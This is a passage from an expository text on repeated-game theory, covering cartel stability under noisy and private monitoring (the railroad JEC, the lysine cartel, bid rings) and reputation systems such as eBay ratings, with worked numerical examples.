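How close the cartel came to monopoly pricing is less certain. Economists measure this with a conduct parameter, which is 0 if firms charge their marginal cost and 1 if they price like a monopolist. If rates fell to marginal cost during price wars, Porter's estimates imply a value of 0.336 in cooperative weeks. Three equal firms in a Cournot equilibrium would reach about the same value without any agreement.

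Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, estimated a much higher figure, 0.85. His model allowed unusually high or low demand in one week to carry over into the next, and he found that shippers responded more strongly to rates than Porter had estimated. A monopolist with such customers would charge a smaller markup, so the railroads' markup was closer to the monopoly level.

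Porter had shown that there were two pricing regimes, but not that the low-price weeks came in unbroken spells or followed suspicious signals. Ellison tested both predictions and found that the low-price weeks did come in spells. Price wars were also more likely after demand was unexpectedly low, or after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, as the theory predicts. But these effects were only marginally significant, and too weak to have deterred a railroad from cheating. Ellison also found signs that some railroads had cut rates secretly, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

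Ellison concluded that the evidence gave the theory "some support". The cartel may have been poorly designed, with punishments too loosely tied to suspicious signals, or he may have missed a stronger trigger. The dates of the price wars may also be wrong. For 1885, the press reports give 12 cooperative weeks, while the statistical estimates that Mariuzzo and Walsh report give 26. An error of a few weeks could hide whatever set off a war. Ellison found less support for a rival theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which cheating is most tempting when demand is temporarily high, so a cartel has to accept lower markups at those times.

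Using data on grain prices, Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the unstable periods to weeks when the New York price differed from the price predicted in the futures market. This supports the idea that outside shocks set off price wars. They found no similar role for unusual market shares. Other explanations depend less on noisy signals. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* links cuts in the official rate to the approaching opening of the lakes and to the entry of new railroads. *The JEC Revisited* points to the railroads' heavy debts. A cartel of express companies in the same period, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns. The records therefore clearly show that the railroads alternated between high and low rates, but the evidence that they did so for Green and Porter's reason is much weaker.

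### What noise costs

The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show how much players lose when the signal is noisy. The payoffs are still 2, 3, 1 and 0, but they are now averages, so a player cannot deduce the other's move from its own earnings. After each round, both players see the same signal, which is either good or bad. It is bad with probability p if both cooperated and with a higher probability, q, if one of them defected. The players cooperate until the first bad signal, then defect forever.

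Let L be the amount by which this arrangement is worth more than permanent defection. Cooperation earns each player 1 more in the current round, and the arrangement survives into the next round with probability 1 − p. This gives

L = 1 + δ(1 − p)L, so L = 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

A player who defects gains 1 now and raises the chance of losing L in the next round by q − p. Cooperation holds if 1 ≤ δ(q − p)L, which simplifies to

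δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

Under perfect monitoring, p is 0 and q is 1, so the minimum δ is 0.5, as before. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the minimum rises to about 0.77. The relationship must then last more than four rounds on average, instead of two.

If a defection at most doubles the chance of a bad signal, this strategy cannot sustain cooperation however patient the players are, because the formula requires a δ of at least 1. A very patient player cares more about the future, but accidents are likely to end the cooperation before long even if that player behaves well.

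Accidents also lower the players' payoffs when cooperation is possible. If p is 0.1, the first bad signal comes after ten rounds on average, after which the players never cooperate again. If δ is 0.9, L is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and the average payoff is 1 + 0.1 × 5.26, or about 1.53. The players lose almost half of what cooperation could have added, although neither ever cheats.

As in Green and Porter's model, the players can reduce this loss with a shorter punishment, in which they defect for a fixed number of rounds after a bad signal and then cooperate again.

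| Length of punishment | Minimum δ | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 10 rounds | 0.79 | 1.63 |
| 5 rounds | 0.87 | 1.73 |

A shorter punishment is a weaker threat, so it deters defection only if the players are more patient. When δ is 0.9, the punishment must last at least five rounds to deter defection. A punishment of three rounds or fewer fails at every δ.

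If the players are always punished together, they cannot average more than 1.75 a round, however long the punishment lasts. Defecting gains a player 1 but raises the chance of punishment by 0.4, so punishment must reduce a player's payoffs by at least 2.5 in present value to deter it. Accidents trigger punishment in one cooperative round out of ten, so each player loses at least 0.25 a round on average, however patient the players are.

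### Signals that show who defected

Both players must suffer in this example because the signal does not show which of them defected. In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public signals that avoids this problem. As Wolitzky states it, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs in the interior of the feasible set that are better for everyone than a one-shot Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires a feasible set in which each player's payoff can vary separately, and a signal that meets a condition called pairwise full rank.

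Pairwise full rank means that a deviation by either of two players changes the probabilities of the signals, and the two players' deviations change them in different ways. It must hold for every pair of players and every efficient combination of actions. A signal that is only good or bad cannot meet this condition. In the example, a defection by A and a defection by B both raise the chance of a bad signal to 0.5, so the players cannot tell which of them defected. If each player has two actions, the signal must have at least three values.

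Market shares could help the railroads identify a likely cheater, because a railroad that secretly cut its rates would tend to gain share. If the Pennsylvania's share rose suspiciously, the cartel could reduce its future allotment and give the traffic to the others. Their gains would offset most of the Pennsylvania's loss, so a false alarm would cost the group very little, whereas a general price war hurts every railroad. Green and Porter's model excludes such targeted punishments by assumption, which is one reason its price wars are unavoidable.

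The theorem gives no figure for how patient the players must be, but δ has to be closer to 1 when the signal is weaker. Even a signal that is almost pure noise can meet the condition, because very patient players can attach large future rewards and losses to small differences in probability.

### Large groups and a single signal

The JEC never had more than five members in these years. In a group of thousands, a single public signal shows so little about any one member that cooperation may require unrealistic patience. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky worked out how the required patience depends on the number of agents, N, and the information in the signal, K, measured in bits per round. A signal with 1,024 possible values carries 10 bits. They assume that the record of each agent's action contains some random error.

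Their result concerns the quantity

(1 − δ)N/K.

If it is very large, every equilibrium gives the agents at most weak incentives to cooperate. On average, they behave almost as if there were no future.

Random inspections show why these three numbers matter. Suppose a group can check K of its N members in each round. A member who cheats has a K/N chance of being caught and can lose at most roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds' worth of payoffs. The expected penalty is therefore at most about K/(N(1 − δ)) rounds' worth, which is the reciprocal of Sugaya and Wolitzky's quantity. With 1,000 members, 10 checks a round and a δ of 0.99, this limit is one round's payoff. With 100,000 members and the same 10 checks, it falls to a hundredth of that, and δ would have to rise to 0.9999 to restore it.

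Inspections of this kind can sustain cooperation if (1 − δ)N/K is small enough, with some extra allowance that grows with the logarithm of N. A large group can therefore cooperate if its information grows with its membership, as it does when a rating system keeps a record for each seller. A single price or pollution reading carries about the same information however many people it covers.

Sugaya and Wolitzky found that groups do far worse if they can only punish everyone together. 1 − δ then has to shrink almost exponentially as the group grows. The best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of apparent cooperators falls below a cutoff. If the cutoff is close to the number expected when everyone cooperates, one member's defection has a fair chance of triggering the punishment, but accidents also trigger it about half the time. Setting the cutoff low enough to make accidental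 punishment rare means that one member's defection almost never affects whether the group is punished.

This problem is severe in a group of 100. Suppose each member appears to defect 10 percent of the time when it cooperates and 90 percent when it defects. Defecting raises a member's payoff by 1, and punishment lowers each punished member's payoff by 1 per round forever. If the group could see each member's record and punish that member alone, the formula above would require a δ of only about 0.59. If it sees only the total and punishes everyone, even the best cutoff requires a δ of about 0.99996, or a relationship that lasts more than 27,000 rounds on average.

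Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reached a related result using differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to limit what a program's output can reveal about any one person in a database. They applied it to the signals in a repeated game. A signal is differentially private if a change in one player's action can raise or lower the probability of any event by no more than a factor of e^ε, plus or minus a small amount γ.

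If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0, one player's defection can raise the probability of an event from 50 percent to at most about 50.5 percent. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the resulting change in the others' behavior can reduce the defector's total payoff by at most about 0.09. Punishment based on that signal therefore cannot deter a defection that gains more than this.

Pai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed δ, every equilibrium comes closer to one-shot play in every round as ε and γ approach zero. They also show that ε and γ approach zero as a group grows for many natural signals, including noisy counts of how many players chose each action. Their theorem covers both private and public signals. It does not apply where one player's action strongly affects another's payoff, because the victim could then infer too much about the offender's action from its own losses.

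## Firms that hid their sales from one another: the lysine cartel

Unlike the railroads, which could at least count one another's cars, the five companies that fixed the world price of lysine in the 1990s could not see their rivals' prices or sales volumes. They relied on the figures each company reported about itself, although each had a reason to lie.

### Quotas, reports and compensation

Feed makers add lysine, an amino acid, to pig and chicken feed to make the animals grow faster. Until 1991, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan and Sewon of South Korea made nearly all of it and fixed prices from time to time. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of the United States opened a plant that roughly doubled the world's capacity, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001). Cheil Jedang of South Korea also entered the market, and the price fell to about 70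 cents a pound.

We know what followed in detail because an ADM executive, Mark Whitacre, secretly recorded the cartel's meetings for the FBI. *United States of America v. Andreas* (2000), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court on two of his colleagues, describes what happened. In June 1992, Ajinomoto, Kyowa and ADM met in Mexico City and easily agreed to raise the price in two steps, to $1.05 and then $1.20. They could not agree on how much each would sell, because ADM wanted a third of the market and Ajinomoto thought that was far too much. The price rose to $1.05 anyway but fell again in the spring of 1993, as companies undercut the agreed price to win orders.

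Each sale was a private deal with an industrial buyer, so a company that lost an order could not easily find out why. Michael Andreas of ADM worried that customers would invent lower offers from rivals to bargain the price down.

That October, Andreas threatened to flood the market unless the companies agreed on quotas. For 1994 they settled on 84,000 tons for Ajinomoto, 67,000 for ADM, 46,000 for Kyowa and 34,000 for Sewon. Cheil held out until March, when it accepted 17,000. (In Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, the quotas are for 1992, but the court dates the first agreement on volumes to late 1993.)

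Every month, each company reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled them into a "scorecard" for the cartel's meetings. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. As long as lysine sold for more than it cost to make, these purchases earned the sellers a profit and so worked as side payments. They also looked innocent, because producers often bought from one another.

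Mimoto testified that cutting the price made no sense once the others guaranteed his company's sales. Terrance Wilson of ADM told the other producers that if he got his 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." The agreed price held in January and February 1994, and ADM ended the year with 68,334 tons. The quotas may not be the only reason the price held, since prices had also risen in the summer of 1993, when commodity markets were strong and there were no quotas.

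Some of the reports were also dishonest. Cheil later admitted giving the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 4 percent of its 1994 quota. The cartel still lasted until the FBI raided ADM's offices in mid-1995. According to the US Department of Justice, similar score sheets and compensation schemes turned up "again and again" in other international cartels.

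### Why private signals are harder to act on

In the earlier example of a noisy signal, the chance of a bad signal was 10 percent after cooperation and 50 percent after a defection. Both players saw the same signal, so after a bad one, each expected the other to defect and had good reason to defect too.

Now suppose that each player sees only its own signal of what the other did, and the errors in the two signals are independent. Each plans to cooperate until it sees a bad signal and then defect forever. After the first round, A sees a bad signal. A knows that B planned to cooperate, so the signal must be an error, and there is a 90 percent chance that B saw a good signal and will keep cooperating.

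If δ is 0.9 and A defects from now on, A's expected total payoff is about 3.27 higher than under permanent mutual defection. If A cooperates for one more round before starting to defect, it is 3.45 higher. A therefore does better to overlook the bad signal, at least for now. But if players overlook bad signals, the threat of punishment no longer deters them from defecting.

Carrying out the threat would leave the players punishing at different times, because B may have seen nothing wrong and may start its own punishment a round or more later. They have no shared event they can use to decide when to start or stop.

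The five lysine producers tried to solve this by reporting their sales to one another. Once all five had reported, they had the same figures to act on, provided the reports were true.

### Why punishing everyone fails

In a simpler version of the problem, the firms can see one another's sales but not one another's prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) analyzed this case in *Collusion under monitoring of sales* and found that a price war that hurts every firm equally may not support any collusion, however patient the firms are.

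Suppose two firms share ten customers, each of whom is equally likely to choose either firm when prices are the same. The firms agree to start a price war if either wins eight or more customers, since a lopsided split suggests cheating. Even when neither firm cheats, a split this lopsided happens 10.94 percent of the time.

If A cuts its price slightly, so that each customer chooses A with 51 percent probability, A's chance of winning at least eight customers rises from 5.47 to 6.21 percent, while B's falls from 5.47 to 4.80 percent. The total risk of a price war barely changes, and for very small price cuts the two effects cancel out exactly. A gains customers at almost no added risk, so the agreed price falls to the level the firms would charge without a cartel.

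This result holds only if total demand is insensitive to price and each firm's sales respond smoothly to small price differences. In Green and Porter's model of price wars, by contrast, a firm that overproduces makes a low market price more likely, so collective punishment deters it.

Payments between the firms solve the problem by treating the one that sold too much differently from the one that sold too little. Suppose that there are *n* firms and that each pays an amount *z* for every unit it sells, which the others share equally. If a firm takes a sale from a rival, it pays *z* and also misses the *z*/(*n* − 1) it would have received. Its cost of making the sale rises by

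*z* × *n*/(*n* − 1).

Each firm then sets its price as if its production costs were higher by this amount, purely to maximize its current profit. The cartel can choose *z* to reach the price it wants. It needs a threat only to make firms pay, and everyone can see a missed payment. Unlike payments that players promise before a single encounter, these depend on the firms wanting to keep dealing with one another.

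### Making honest reports worthwhile

When sales are secret too, a firm can reduce its payment by reporting fewer of them. If the firms knew total demand, they could add up the reports and punish everyone when the sum did not match. When total demand is uncertain, a low sum may mean that a firm lied or that customers bought less.

Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 model deals with this by making the cartel more likely to break up when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides a sale saves a payment but puts its future profits at risk. This rule also tempts firms to report too much, which the model prevents by adding a high risk of breakup when total reported sales exceed what customers could possibly have bought.

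An example with two firms shows how the incentives balance. Total demand is 8, 9 or 10 units with equal probability, and neither firm sees the total. Each firm pays the other 1 for every unit it reports selling. By the formula above, this has the same effect as raising its cost per unit by 2, and we assume that prices rise by the same amount. Each firm sells 4.5 units on average, so it earns an extra 9 per period from the cartel.

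The firms use a random draw that both can see to decide whether the cartel continues. The chance that it ends for good is 2 percent for each unit by which the reported total falls short of 10, and 30 percent if the total is above 10. With honest reports, the average risk is 2 percent per period. If δ is 0.9, the cartel is worth

9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 76.3

to each firm. A report that raises the risk of breakup by 2 percentage points therefore costs a firm 0.9 × 0.02 × 76.3, or about 1.37.

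| False report | Effect on payment | Effect on expected future profit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit too few | +1.00 | −1.37 | −0.37 |
| One unit too many, when demand was 8 or 9 | −1.00 | +1.37 | +0.37 |
| One unit too many, when demand was 10 | −1.00 | −20.59 | −21.59 |

A firm never gains by under-reporting its sales. It gains by over-reporting if demand was low, but it doesn't know whether demand was low. Suppose each customer was equally likely to choose either firm, and one firm sold only 2 units. That firm can infer that demand was probably low, but there is about a 20 percent chance that demand was 10. Reporting a third unit would therefore cost the firm about 3.9 on average, so it does better to report truthfully.

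A cartel with no risk of breakup would be worth 90 to each firm. The risk that keeps the reports truthful lowers that value by about 15 percent, even though no firm lies. Less patient firms need a larger risk of breakup, at least 3.1 percentage points per missing unit when δ is 0.8, compared with 1.4 when it is 0.9.

Patience is not enough if demand is too unpredictable. When a rise in costs raises prices one for one, as here, Harrington and Skrzypacz's condition is

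average demand/(maximum demand − average demand) > *n* − 1.

In the example, the left side is 9 and the right side is 1. If demand were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, both sides would be 1 and the scheme would fail at every δ, because breakups after honest reports would cancel the whole gain. For five firms and evenly spread demand, the highest possible total must be less than five thirds of the lowest. Only unpredictable changes in demand matter here, so a predictable seasonal change does no harm.

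The model also assumes that total demand does not respond to price. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider this plausible because lysine accounts for a very small part of the cost of feed. The European Commission describes buyers as more sensitive to price, using computers to find the cheapest feed recipe and switching between lysine and soybeans as prices moved. Soybean prices were public, so the producers could have allowed for some of these changes in demand. Harrington and Skrzypacz expect their scheme to still work if demand responds to price, but they did not prove it.

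It is also unclear whether the cartel had a rule about breaking up after low reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that cartels discuss such rules, and they assume members understood the danger without spelling it out. Their model therefore shows how quotas, reports and compensation could have kept the producers honest, but not how the producers actually reasoned.

### What the general theorems require

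The lysine scheme has to give each firm a reason to report honestly because nobody else sees its sales. Kandori and Matsushima's 1998 folk theorem avoids this problem by having players report on one another. As McLean, Obara and Postlewaite summarize it in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2024), the theorem requires that, for any two players, the combined signals of all the others reveal statistically whether one of the two has deviated, and which one. The theorem therefore needs at least three players.

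A player's report then need not affect its own future payoff, so the player does equally well by lying or telling the truth. A small benefit from lying could therefore upset the arrangement. McLean and colleagues prove a folk theorem in which every lie that affects future play lowers the liar's payoff. This stricter standard can rule out some payoffs that the usual folk theorem allows.

Takuo Sugaya later proved a folk theorem for players who cannot communicate. It holds for almost any pattern of private signals, if each player's signal can take enough different values and the players are patient enough. But as McLean and colleagues point out, proofs without communication usually rely on equilibria in which players are exactly indifferent between some of their choices. In one common type, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the others have seen, so no player has to guess whether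 a rival saw the same bad signal.

Sugaya's theorem shows that very patient players can cooperate without communicating. They still have to know the payoffs and how likely each signal is, and they have to coordinate on complicated strategies. A scorecard was much simpler for the five lysine companies, whose executives could meet in person.

### When seeing less helps

Some cartels have hidden their members' individual sales from one another, though we might expect them to share as much as possible if private information makes cooperation harder. In the 1990s, makers of isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around at their meetings in Italy. Each firm secretly added its own sales, and all of them saw the total, so each could work out its own market share but not the others'.

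*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) offers an explanation for this secrecy. Information helps a cartel detect cheating and set prices that suit current demand, but it also helps a firm choose when and where to cheat. The second effect dominates in the paper's model of a cartel in which each firm agrees to sell only in its home territory. A firm can see when a rival enters its territory, and it knows its own customers well enough to set the best price there, so data about other territories would only help it cheat by selling in them.

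One of their examples has ten firms, and demand in each territory is either high or low. Every firm sees total sales. If demand has a 90 percent chance of staying the same from one period to the next, a firm that knows only the total can expect to gain about 1.07 by raiding a typical foreign territory. A firm that also sees each rival's prices and sales knows where demand was high and can undercut each rival by just enough, which raises the expected gain to about 1.35. The δ needed to prevent raids rises from about 0.79 to 0.82.

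The historical evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. European makers of copper plumbing tubes, who also protected one another's home markets, replaced a spreadsheet of individual deliveries with industry totals as their cartel became better organized. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals divided up markets in this way, compared with 10 of 20 others, but the difference is not statistically significant. Firms may also have concealed their figures simply because they did not want rivals to have them. Concealment also had a drawback, since a cartel that knows only the total cannot tell which firms owe compensation.

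Court rulings on a bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori provide clearer evidence of motive. Local builders took turns winning construction contracts while the others deliberately bid too high. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) examines the ring's behavior in a 2006 auction for a housing complex about 17 times the size of the ring's usual contracts. Such a valuable contract gives builders more reason to underbid the chosen winner.

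The chosen winner, Imakatsu Construction, had the other four bidders' project plans collected until the day before the auction, so they could not easily estimate costs. An associate waited until the day of the auction to tell them what to bid, and never revealed Imakatsu's bid. They bid between 705 and 723 million yen, while Imakatsu bid 630 million. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4 percent of the town's maximum price, compared with an average of 0.94 percent in the other auctions. According to the court, the ring set the losing bids that high to make Imakatsu's bid hard to guess.

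Kawai and colleagues show why a firm might give up money in this way. In a simple example with no building costs, each loser values its future in the ring at 100. If the losers know the winning bid, it cannot exceed 100, because one of them would undercut it slightly and take the contract. If the winner instead chooses a secret bid at random, it can bid up to 150. The probability that its bid is above any amount *b* between 100 and 150 is 100/*b*. A cheat who bids 125 then wins 80 percent of the time and earns 100 on average, which is no better than staying loyal. The average winning bid rises to about 140.

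Imakatsu concealed its plans, but the bids became known after the auction, so the ring could still identify and punish a cheat. Secrecy in the graphite cartel also covered what firms had already done.

The usual view that more observation helps holds when everyone knows the current costs and demand, and all firms see the same signals and act only on those signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that better information cannot then reduce the highest profit a cartel can sustain, because the firms could always agree to act on a less precise version of that information. Such an agreement does not work for private information, because a firm can use it without the others knowing. In related work, they found that perfect monitoring is also best for firms that compete repeatedly in the same market with linear demand.

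Between these cases, a moderate amount of information can be best for the cartel. In a version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's model where firms do not always notice raids on their home territory, too little information lets raids go unpunished, and too much makes them more profitable. The best amount is lower when demand changes slowly, because old figures then better predict where a raid would be profitable.

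## Strangers who trade once: online ratings and community punishment

Buyers on eBay, the online auction site, often deal with a seller only once, whereas the lysine producers dealt with the same four rivals month after month. The buyers pay first, have to trust a stranger to send what the listing described, and can seldom turn to the courts. Even so, 84 million people traded goods worth $60 billion on eBay in 2007.

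A bad rating works by putting off later buyers. The punishment therefore comes from people the seller has not harmed, and cooperation depends on what those people know.

### What a good record is worth

Ratings deter cheating only if sellers lose more from a bad record than they gain by cheating. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured part of that loss with the help of a dealer in old postcards who had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers. He sold matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his established name and the other to a new identity. In 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63 percent of its lots and the new identities sold 56 percent. Buyers were willing to pay the established name about 8 percent more, though the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 18 percent.

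In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from some of the new identities and gave them one or two negative ratings. These made no detectable difference in 35 pairs of lots. This is surprising because bad ratings predicted more bad ratings in earlier eBay data. Sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings drew a neutral or negative rating on 2.5 percent of sales if they already had one, and on 0.7 percent if they had none. Thirty-five pairs may be too few to show the effect. The 15 earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues review also had mixed results. Most found that positive ratings raise prices or sales, but three found no effect, and the estimates for negative ratings range from no effect to an 11 percent lower price for a coin seller who goes from two negatives to three.

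### Retaliation against honest buyers

Negative ratings were also rare, about 1 percent of those sellers received, partly because sellers could rate buyers in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left ratings about 70 percent of the time, so if they had acted independently, both would have done so in 49 percent of transactions. The actual figure was 64 percent. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second in more than 85 percent of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

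Many eBay buyers also sell there and need a good score, so an unhappy buyer had reason to keep quiet rather than risk a bad rating in return. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21 percent of transactions, far more than the ratings suggested. But abolishing sellers' ratings of buyers could also reduce reporting by satisfied buyers, who were encouraged to leave ratings by the hope of a good one in return. Fewer buyers left ratings on sites where they could expect nothing back.

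The researchers compared two remedies in a laboratory market where sellers chose how much of the promised quality to deliver. Under eBay's existing rules, participants achieved 47 percent of the possible gains from trade. Letting buyers add a second rating that sellers could not answer raised the gains by 27 percent. Hiding the buyer's and seller's ratings until both had submitted them or time ran out raised the gains by 16 percent, which was not statistically significant. eBay introduced an anonymous version of the second rating in spring 2007.

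In May 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. eBay said that fear of retaliation had made some buyers reluctant to hold sellers accountable. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report that marketplace quality then improved. They attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers behaving better.

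Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) instead attribute most of the improvement to better seller behavior. An earlier version of their work, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2013), reports that buyers became more satisfied, especially with sellers who had been poorly rated, but that sellers did not leave more often. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a bad seller who stays but sells less counts as an improvement in the market's membership only under the first account. The difference matters for the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of future losses changes what agents do, because ratings can also work by steering buyers away from sellers whose behavior never changes.

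### New names and newcomers' dues

A bad rating does not punish a seller who can drop the name attached to it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) asked how much cooperation remains when new names are free. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Each payoff in the model is 1 less than the one used here, so the incentives are the same.

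If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by defecting for one round against anyone who has just defected without cause. But if players can change their names freely, one could defect in every round and return as a newcomer each time to avoid punishment. Everyone could respond by defecting after any defection, but then one mistake or one troublemaker would end cooperation for the whole population.

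A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates, and the established player sometimes defects and takes the 3. Suppose α is 0.1. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 now and has a 90 percent chance of still being there in the next round, so starting again as a newcomer must cost at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Established players achieve this by defecting against about 58 percent of the newcomers they meet. Since they keep part of what the newcomers lose, the average payoff falls only from 2 to

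2 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 1.95.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Honest newcomers have to accept it too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have changed their names. People who traded cards for the game *Magic* online had a similar custom, in which the trader without a reputation sent the first card. The lower prices that buyers paid the postcard dealer's new identities may be another example of this treatment.

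An entry fee would also deter name changes, but a fee large enough to deter rich players might keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed that an intermediary issue each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community. The intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Other players can then distrust anyone without a certificate, and honest newcomers don't have to pay an entry fee.

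### Punishment by contagion

In theory, players can cooperate even if nobody keeps a record and they cannot recognize one another. Michihiro Kandori showed this in 1992, and Glenn Ellison extended the result in 1994. Wolitzky describes their method as grim trigger adapted to strangers. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners.

Suppose one of 1,000 players starts to defect and never stops. Anyone who meets a defector defects from the next round on, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, reaching about 32 after five rounds and about 640 after ten. Compared with steady cooperation, the original defector gains 1 in each round against a cooperator and loses 1 in each round against another defector. Because the gains come first, the later losses deter only patient players, but a δ of about 0.93 is enough.

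Because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, a much larger group needs only a little more patience. In a group of a million, the defections take about twice as long to spread, and the minimum δ rises to about 0.965. What matters is that

(1 − δ) log *N*

is small, where *N* is the size of the group.

A patient player who meets the first defector may not carry out the threat, because defecting would spread the contagion and destroy the cooperation that player still enjoys. Ellison solved this by reducing the punishment until it was only just enough to deter a player from defecting first. For example, all players may return to cooperation after a random signal that everyone can see. Once others have begun to defect, a player has less cooperation left to protect, so defecting too becomes the better choice.

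This milder version can survive rare mistakes in a group of fixed size. It breaks down if the group grows while each member's error rate stays the same, because somebody then makes a mistake in nearly every round.

### A few who always defect

Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky found a worse problem in 2020. If each player has a small, independent chance, ε, of always defecting, average payoffs in a large enough group fall almost to the level of mutual defection in every equilibrium, however patient the players are. This rules out contagion and every other anonymous scheme.

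In their proof, a normal player can imitate one of the permanent defectors. To everyone else, the group then looks exactly as if it had one more permanent defector. With 1,000 players and an ε of 1 percent, the chance of exactly 10 permanent defectors is 12.6 percent and the chance of exactly 11 is 11.4 percent. The group can hardly treat these two cases differently, so the imitator provokes almost no extra punishment and avoids the payoff loss from cooperating in every round. Normal players would therefore all imitate the defectors unless they already defected nearly all the time under their own strategy.

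Smaller groups are safer because they may contain no permanent defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the gains from trade do not depend on group size, the best size is on the order of 1/ε, or roughly a hundred players when ε is 1 percent.

Players who can recognize one another can instead play grim trigger separately with each partner, so that a permanent defector spoils only its own relationships. But in a group of *N*, a player meets any given partner only once in *N* − 1 rounds on average. If we ignore the permanent defectors, the threat of losing one partner's cooperation deters defection only if δ is at least (*N* − 1)/*N*.

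| Group size | Minimum δ with contagion | Minimum δ with separate grim triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.965 | 0.999999 |

Remembering partners therefore helps only if pairs meet often, which means that (1 − δ)*N* must be small. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that when (1 − δ)*N* is large and a few players always defect, cooperation again fails in every equilibrium. Each player learns only whether its current partner cooperated, so it needs on the order of *N* rounds to learn about everybody. By then, rewards and punishments are too distant to matter. Seeing the latest moves of ten other randomly chosen players each round would not change this in a large enough group.

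When partners gossip before they play, telling each other what they think of everyone else in the group, the information exchanged in one meeting grows with the size of the group. News of a defection then spreads about as fast as contagion, but it also identifies the defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that such gossip makes cooperation possible again when (1 − δ) log *N* is small.

People also need a reason to pass the news on truthfully. S. Nageeb Ali and David Miller, whose work Wolitzky surveys, found that temporary ostracism of offenders can provide that reason, but permanent ostracism cannot.

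### What a record must contain

On a site as large as eBay, word of mouth would take too long to reach a seller's next customer, so each trader needs a record that the next partner can see. The simplest record lists only what a person did. Biologists who study indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, call this image scoring. One flaw is that refusing to cooperate with a cheat lowers a person's score as much as cheating does.

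This flaw is serious. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whether the partner cooperates (2 instead of 3) or defects (0 instead of 1). Players will cooperate with good partners only if a cooperative entry in their record raises their future payoff by at least 1, and will defect against bad partners only if it raises that payoff by at most 1. The entry must therefore be worth exactly 1, which leaves players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 3, the entry would have to be worth at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible.

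In games like this second one, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which players strictly prefer to follow their strategies. Cooperation based on past actions alone is possible in the opposite case, where a player gives up more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. Wolitzky reports that even then, occasional errors make the conditions for cooperation stricter.

The alternative is to judge a person's standing, which takes into account whether a refusal was justified and requires little extra information. Under one rule, a record stays good as long as both players cooperated or both defected in every past encounter. Two players with good records cooperate, and if either has a bad record, both defect. A justified refusal is then part of a mutual defection and doesn't harm the refuser's record, while defecting against a cooperator makes the defector's record bad. Patient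 players can sustain cooperation this way in an unlimited population, and Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Wolitzky showed that it can survive a small rate of error.

Clark and colleagues also found that records of past actions alone are enough to sustain cooperation if players can punish by walking away. Nobody who expects a partner to cooperate wants to walk away, so a refusal to deal never looks like an attempt to exploit someone. Buyers on eBay punish sellers this way, which helps explain why a record of the seller's conduct can work there without one of each buyer's.

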